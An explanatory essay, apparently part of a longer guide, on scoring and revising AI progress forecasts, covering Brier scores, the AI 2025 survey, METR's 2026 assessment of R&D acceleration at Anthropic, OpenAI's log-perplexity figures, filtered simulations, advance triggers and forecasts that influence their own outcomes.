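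Graders also have to choose how to treat predictions that come true late. State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades its own forecasts after twelve months and counts late ones as misses. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, and a year later it marked this wrong, though the prediction has since come true. A pace multiplier gives partial credit in such cases. The stricter rule suits anyone who has to act by a deadline, while the multiplier is more useful for estimating when the rest of a scenario might happen.

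### Scoring two forecasters on the same questions

A pace multiplier measures one scenario against events, but it can't show whether a rival scenario did better. That comparison requires both forecasters to give probabilities for the same events.

| Event | Ana | Ben | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.1 | No |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better:

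Ana: (0.2² + 0.4² + 0.3²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.10

Ben: (0.6² + 0.5² + 0.1²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.21

Both did better than someone who always answers 50%, which scores 0.25. Ben was closer on the third event, but Ana gained more on the first.

The likelihood ratio compares how probable each forecaster had made the whole set of outcomes:

Ana: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336

Ben: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.180

ratio = 0.336 ÷ 0.180 ≈ 1.9

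The three questions provide only weak evidence for Ana's view of AI over Ben's. A reader who began by thinking the two views equally likely to be right should now give Ana's a 65% chance, or odds of 1.9 to 1.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the events are independent. Suppose the first two both depend on whether AI research speeds up, and each forecaster thinks they go together as closely as possible. Then Ana's chance of both happening is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4. When the third event is included, the ratio is only 0.42 ÷ 0.36, or about 1.2, and even odds move to 54%. The events in AI forecasts often share a cause, so ten benchmark questions may provide little more evidence than two or three.

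The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's prediction. If no powerful AI exists by July 2027, that outcome had a probability of 94% on Redwood's view and 50% on the view assumed for Anthropic. The ratio is 1.9 in Redwood's favour, which again moves even odds to 65%. If powerful AI does arrive by then, the ratio is 8.3 in Anthropic's favour, and even odds move to 89%. But Anthropic did not state a probability, which makes a failed prediction harder to count against it. If it meant 25%, a failure would give a ratio of only 1.25.

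*AI 2027* gives no probabilities for most of its claims, so they can't be given Brier scores. The scenario can also look accurate without being better supported than its critics' views. Matthew Barnett doubts that US economic growth will exceed 15% in any year up to 2029, yet he predicted in 2025 that *AI 2027* would look roughly correct until about then. Two or three accurate years would therefore be about as likely under his view as under the scenario, giving a likelihood ratio close to 1. A reader of Second Thoughts made a similar point by dividing the scenario into two parts, fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a huge jump. Accurate predictions about the ordinary progress are only weak evidence that the jump will follow.

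### How 421 forecasters did on 2025

The AI 2025 survey collected forecasts from 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares the respondents' median forecasts with what happened.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
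|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

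The forecasters did well on benchmarks, but those who answered late had a much easier question about FrontierMath. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score on that benchmark from 2% to 24%. The RE-Bench outcome is uncertain because it comes from one model's results on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have scored higher.

Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for December was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold, so most of the error came from the growth rate.

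Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody could grade that question.

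Survey respondents who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the rest. Respondents with later dates were slightly more accurate overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A full year of results therefore gave almost no reason to prefer either group's long-term view. Epoch AI points out that people with later dates may also expect rapid gains on benchmarks but think that benchmarks mean less.

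The sample was also narrow. AI Digest recruited mostly through X and its own newsletter, and half the respondents expected such AI by 2030. Their underestimate of revenue is more striking because they were AI enthusiasts. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue.

The follow-up, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, adds a question about uplift. If people answer it for a few years in a row, forecasters will finally have a record for uplift, the quantity their dates depend on most.

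### Markets, panels and registered doubts

Metaculus has a series of questions about *AI 2027*, covering AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. The scenario's authors gave input on the questions, but anyone can forecast, and the site records what each person predicted and when. Once enough of the questions resolve, readers could use these records to compare how accurately believers and sceptics predicted the same events.

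Traders on the prediction market site Manifold bet play money on individual claims in a market called *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* In March 2026 they gave a 70% chance that the leading company's revenue for the year would reach $45 billion and a 9% chance that the Chinese government would nationalise AI research. They also gave a 28% chance that a public model trained with 10²⁷ operations had come out by the end of 2025, though that deadline had passed more than two months earlier. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, so the traders could not be sure whether this had happened. The odds reflect the views of only a few dozen people.

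Expert panels have less of a track record so far. The main scenario question in Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* will not resolve until the end of 2030. Some experts have already been wrong on narrower questions. Epoch AI cites a study in which superforecasters and biology specialists drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biological work, as did the survey's respondents.

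Individual predictions are easier to collect but not representative. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor checked a dozen predictions about 2025 and found one correct and another partly correct. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, who said that no single system would solve more than four of a fixed list of tasks that year. Taylor marked Amodei's claim about code false. Nearly all the errors overestimated AI, but she warned that people who make bold near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from it. Her own prediction was wrong because she underestimated how fast reasoning models would improve.

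In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), the sceptic Taylor Lunt predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, or substantially speed up software projects. He also predicts that, contrary to *AI 2027*, nobody will be making games of 2025 quality in a single month by July 2027. These are good tests, but his prediction that AI will still make mistakes no five-year-old would make is much safer, because a single silly answer from any model would seem to confirm it.

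In a reply to Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027*, an *AI 2027* co-author agreed with most of the list of predictions in the median case. One exception was Lunt's prediction that AI still won't be able to tell novel, funny jokes. The co-author thought it plausible that AI already could. Most of the list can therefore do little to show which of them forecasts better, unless both give each item a probability and those probabilities differ.

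Some forecasts become doubtful within weeks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made predictions in mid-January, and by early March its author thought the one for METR's time horizon was clearly too low. It also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a run of AI proofs, the author decided that this prediction had failed, then looked again and found the case more ambiguous. Proving a theorem worthy of a journal is not the same as publishing a paper in one, which is what the prediction was about.

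### Few resolved forecasts and few outside checks

Sarma and colleagues at RAND conclude that the field lacks both resolved forecasts and independent validation. Success on short-term questions may not make up for the lack of resolved forecasts, since a person can be well calibrated about next year's benchmark scores and badly calibrated about AGI. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

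Influential forecasting models usually come from a single person or team. Sarma and colleagues found that outsiders had not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Titotal and Peter Johnson did much of this for the model behind *AI 2027*, and their corrections moved its forecast date by more than two years, which suggests that regular reviews of other models might also lead to large corrections. In weather forecasting and economics, competing research groups and public agencies do this work routinely.

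The tests and institutions used to grade forecasts also need to be independent. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who contributed learned this only when OpenAI announced o3's score. FrontierMath was one of the five benchmarks in the AI 2025 survey, so the survey's best-looking forecast rests partly on a test with a conflict of interest. Sarma and colleagues want universities, governments and civil society groups to compare forecasts with outcomes, and forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

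Language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of RAND's text, and people reviewed it. That is awkward for a text that argues for independence from AI companies, and it is a good reason to check the studies it cites. The claim about missing validation is easier to test, because readers can pick any well-known AI timelines model and look for a second team that has rerun it.

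## Revising a scenario or forecast when evidence arrives

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later once and then earlier three times. It explained each change, so readers can check how much came from new data, a different model or the forecasters' judgement.

### The forecasts from April 2025 to November 2026

The dates are for different milestones, and a change in date means little unless both forecasts are for the same one. The table gives medians except where it states a chance. "AGI" here is the milestone the team now calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

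| Forecast made | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | Kokotajlo: 2028 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: mid-2032, then early 2032 | – | Kokotajlo: December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | – | About 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 | Kokotajlo: end of 2028; Lifland: about 2030 | – |
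| 10 November 2026 | – | All the forecasters: 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The table leaves out the coding dates from April 2025 because they were for the superhuman coder, not the Automated Coder.

The December 2025 dates were later largely because of the new model, in which AI gave researchers less help before it could do all the coding. In April 2026 the team changed the inputs instead. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and Kokotajlo and colleagues added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the simple formula for extending a trend, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time moved his date about 14 months earlier. His lower requirement for the time horizon, which was a judgement, moved it about six months earlier. By that rough split, about 70% of the change came from data. Lifland's date moved about as far, although the team reported a lower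 requirement only for Kokotajlo.

The team also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was close. If nobody at those companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be slight evidence for it.

The August change came mostly from the model, to which the team had added uplift and revenue as anchors. Dates moved by only six or seven months. Lifland and colleagues said they felt somewhat more confident, but they were badly surprised less than three months later.

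A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expects to move her date earlier, she should do it now. Three revisions in the same direction in 2026 may mean the team was reacting too slowly to evidence. But this is weak evidence, because three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way.

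### What METR found inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and surveys of employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their conclusions.

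The main public measurement is that benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. METR also considered evidence it could not publish. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought other factors had contributed a lot in late 2025.

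The benchmark result depends heavily on how the analyst calculates it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the scores understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

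Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are also missing. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

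Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason to withhold them, though it is also convenient for a company with rivals. Without the details, outsiders can examine the 1.9 figure but not the 80% figure, and the revised forecasts depend on both. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that members of METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence.

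Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes another concern, that METR can study Anthropic only while Anthropic cooperates. Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, which the co-author declined. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. These ties are a reason to want a second team to examine the same data, though they don't show that anyone distorted the findings.

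### Evidence from OpenAI

Within three weeks, OpenAI published two sets of figures that could serve as a partial check. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, includes OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index, which resembles the one METR used. Mother Jones reports that progress had sped up only slightly by this measure.

The other measure, log-perplexity, seems to show a much larger change. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. OpenAI released log-perplexity figures for 13 models, all tested on the same held-out set of OpenAI's own code before fine-tuning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

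OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the test set is small and the graph may not correct for a change in how the models split up text. He adds that the figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models improved greatly in that period through later stages of training. A sevenfold change in this measure therefore doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

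The OpenAI figures support METR's finding that something sped up in 2026. They give much less support to the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up. That claim matters more for the forecast, because a speed-up caused by AI can lead to further speed-ups.

### From twice as fast to a 1.7-fold speed-up

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure:

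1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The result is sensitive to both inputs. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the speed-up would be 1.45. If AI caused 80% of it but progress was 1.3 times as fast as before, the speed-up would be 1.24.

A 1.7-fold speed-up is large compared with the one in *AI 2027*. At the end of 2026 in that scenario, software research is 1.9 times as fast, but overall progress is only about 1.45 times as fast because about half of it comes from computing power. Lifland and colleagues calculated that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on this measure, although in August they had put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. Both results can be true because the overall pace averages many subjects, such as revenue and data centres.

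Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, estimated how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double. If half of past progress came from software and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must triple. If two-thirds came from software, it must grow 2.5 times as fast. She used a range of 2 to 3. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as their labour, labour must speed up by the square of the software figure, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settled on about 10.

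Cotra's estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff reported. She found the match surprisingly good but said the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. The match is only modest support for her estimate, because her method could also have accommodated staff reports of a 5-fold or 20-fold gain.

Some people had expected what METR reported. Zvi notes that a document published with Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. He argues that anyone who made a large revision in November had failed to make smaller ones earlier. His argument fits the dates, since the team's last forecast was from August and it could have issued a short correction in September.

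### Filtering simulated futures

In August, fewer than 4% of the futures simulated with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, had AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues revised the forecast by discarding every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, while keeping the same equations and parameter ranges.

Suppose the computer has simulated 1,000 futures and 40 of them match. The forecaster sorts those 40 by the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher, and the date in the middle is the new median. Invented numbers show how far this can move a forecast:

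| | Arrives by the end of 2027 | Arrives later or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures that match | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Futures that do not match | 70 | 890 | 960 |
| All futures | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 10% before filtering and 30 out of 40, or 75%, afterwards.

The new figure depends entirely on the 4% of original runs in the model's tail. If ten of the 890 slow futures had also matched, the original forecast would still be 10% and nobody would have noticed the difference in August, but the filtered forecast would be 30 out of 50, or 60%. Forecasters probably think hardest about the middle of each parameter's range, so the tail is likely to be the least carefully designed part of the model. Simulating 25,000 futures would leave 1,000 matches and reduce the effect of chance, but the extra runs would come from the same doubtful parameter ranges.

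Filtering also limits the explanations to those the model already contains. In the team's matching futures, AI had typically reached a median researcher's level of research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run) by September 2026. An AI that good is close to replacing researchers, so the filtered date is very early. But Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly sped up research by assisting people rather than by working on its own. If the speed-up came from huge numbers of assistants with mediocre taste, full automation could be further away than the matching futures imply.

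The team compared the filtered model with several simpler methods.

| Method | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model, keeping futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of research uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
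| Exponential growth of the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

When Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later. Even then, the speed-up would have grown from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold in six months, with the gain above 1 doubling every 3.3 months.

The team was right not to adopt February as its own forecast. The simpler methods make 2027 more credible, but they aren't independent evidence, since nearly all of them rely on data from one company. The alarmed forecasts that followed aren't independent either. Cotra and the AI Futures forecasters drew on the same METR report, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's draft, so their agreement should count for little more than one well-informed opinion.

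### When the evidence itself may be wrong

Filtering treats the 1.7-fold speed-up as a fact. A forecaster who isn't sure of it can blend the futures that match with those that don't:

new chance = (chance the speed-up is real × 75%) + (chance it is not × 7%)

The 7% comes from the 70 early arrivals among the 960 futures that did not match. If she is 60% sure that the speed-up is real, the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 48%. The chance is 68% if she is 90% sure and 28% if she is 30% sure.

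To decide how sure to be, she can start from the 4% and ask how likely METR was to report such a speed-up in each case. Suppose the chance was 90% if the speed-up was real and 5% if it was not:

(0.04 × 0.9) ÷ (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.05) ≈ 43%

Even a report 18 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other leaves her probability for the event below 50%, because she thought it so improbable to begin with.

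But the 4% came from a model that she now has reason to distrust. Suppose that in August she gave the model only an 80% chance of being roughly right, and thought that if it was wrong, a speed-up this large had a 30% chance. Her starting probability would then have been:

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30% = 9.2%

Given the same report, she is now 65% sure that the speed-up is real. If it is, her trust in the model should fall from 80% to 35%, because the speed-up was so unlikely under the model. She then has less reason to rely on the model's filtered dates, even though she filtered the model because of that surprise. In that case it makes sense to use other methods as well, as the team did.

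Zvi sensibly advises against any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if nothing decisive happens that year.

### New parameters, a new model or a new scenario

Changing a parameter is enough when the surprise is about a quantity already in the model and the new value was reasonably likely, as with the doubling time in April. When an outcome was very unlikely under every forecaster's parameters, the equations may be missing something. Only widening the parameter ranges until the outcome fits would give the right figure for November without showing what else the model gets wrong. Lifland and colleagues listed both kinds of error as possible explanations. Until they know which is correct, they could publish a separate forecast for each.

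Before revising a trend, a forecaster also has to check that it has really changed. A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, even if the apparent change is noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a better test, fitting several curves to part of the data and comparing how well each predicts the rest. By April 2026, three of the four capability measures that Epoch AI tested showed strong evidence of acceleration, which it attributed to reasoning models. The same test would be useful for METR's benchmark series, although a year of data after October 2025 leaves few points to hold back for testing.

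A new scenario is necessary when evidence contradicts the causes of the events in the old one. If AI research speeds up earlier than in *AI 2027*, a reader can move the events to earlier dates. But changing the dates isn't enough if several companies are level and nobody has stolen a model, because one company's lead and the theft of its model help cause the race in *AI 2027*.

Scenario sets used for planning can go years between revisions. The UK Government Office for Science replaced its 2023 scenarios after about two and a half years. Climate researchers wait years for a new round of model comparisons before revising theirs. The AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates, but work on *AI 2040* delayed the one it published in August.

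Revising less often has advantages for a shared baseline. A department that has spent six months testing a policy against Take-Off can't repeat the work every quarter, and two departments can't compare results if one used the spring version and the other the autumn version. The office could keep the scenarios fixed for two or three years and publish a short note every few months on which ones recent evidence has made more likely. A note like that might have stopped some readers from treating RCP8.5 as the expected case.

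### Triggers fixed in advance

A forecaster who decides what counts as a surprise only after the evidence arrives can always find a reason not to revise her forecast. Deciding in advance which results would prompt a revision makes this harder. For example, Redwood Research set out markers for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI, and each time a marker is not met, a reader can lower the probability they assign to the prediction.

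The AI Futures team's model was ready in August, so the team could also have filtered the futures for several possible results, such as speed-ups of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.7, and published the median date for each. Critics could then have objected to the February 2027 result before anyone knew whether it would matter. The team would also have seen how far a single report could move its forecast, which might have made the team less confident.

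Companies use triggers to decide on safety measures. According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

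People can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed because the trigger doesn't specify how much certainty is necessary. METR's benchmark estimate is 1.9, just below the threshold of 2, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that acts when the best estimate reaches 2 would wait for more data, while one that acts when it can't rule out 2 would already have acted. METR also compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may differ from the "fastest sustained rate" in the policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

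OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the leading companies to agree on common limits, based partly on log-perplexity. They would promise not to go below a given log-perplexity until their ability to monitor AI reached a defined milestone. The Free Press Journal reports that GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 and that powerful mathematical and hacking skills appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

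Companies can reach a limit like this sooner than people expect. Log-perplexity would take over two years to fall by 0.05 at the pre-2026 rate, but only about four months at the later rate. Applying the same limit to several companies is also hard because, as Zvi notes, scores depend on the test data and on how a model splits up text. The companies would need a shared test set and an outside body to run it.

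A government department can set a more modest trigger. It could decide that if two independent evaluators put the speed-up from AI at 1.5 or more, it will retest its retraining scheme against Take-Off within a month. Naming the evaluators beforehand prevents officials from choosing others who give a lower estimate, and committing to the retest means they can't respond with only a meeting.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

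A forecast about AI can affect how AI develops. Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would make it incredibly urgent to pause or slow development. Kokotajlo had already testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. If such warnings persuade governments to act, the Superhuman AI Researcher won't arrive in 2027, and the forecast may look wrong because governments heeded it.

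An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 5% chance with one. If a slowdown is 20% likely, the overall chance is:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%

The forecaster publishes 49%, which alarms officials and raises the chance of a slowdown to 40%. This lowers the overall chance to 38%, so the published forecast is now too high. If each percentage point in the published forecast adds 0.4 points to the chance of a slowdown, the forecaster should publish 40%, which stays correct after officials react to it.

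Nobody knows how large that reaction would be for AI, and a forecaster who lowered her figure to allow for it might also weaken the warning. Publishing the three inputs separately is more useful, because officials can then see what would happen if they did nothing, and their response changes only one input, the chance of a slowdown.

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. A company that believes its rival is close to automating research may spend more and test less, and so automate its own research sooner. Investors may respond similarly. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings, and evidence that the company's AI was improving at a record pace could have helped it raise money for more chips. In defending the redactions, McCandlish assumed that even the evidence behind a forecast can speed up development. Pachocki accepted that OpenAI's figures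 would help competitors see where the company stood.

These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either. Before publishing an alarming date, a team can at least write down how it expects governments, companies and investors to respond. If development then slows, that record will be better evidence than the team's later account for judging whether the forecast contributed.
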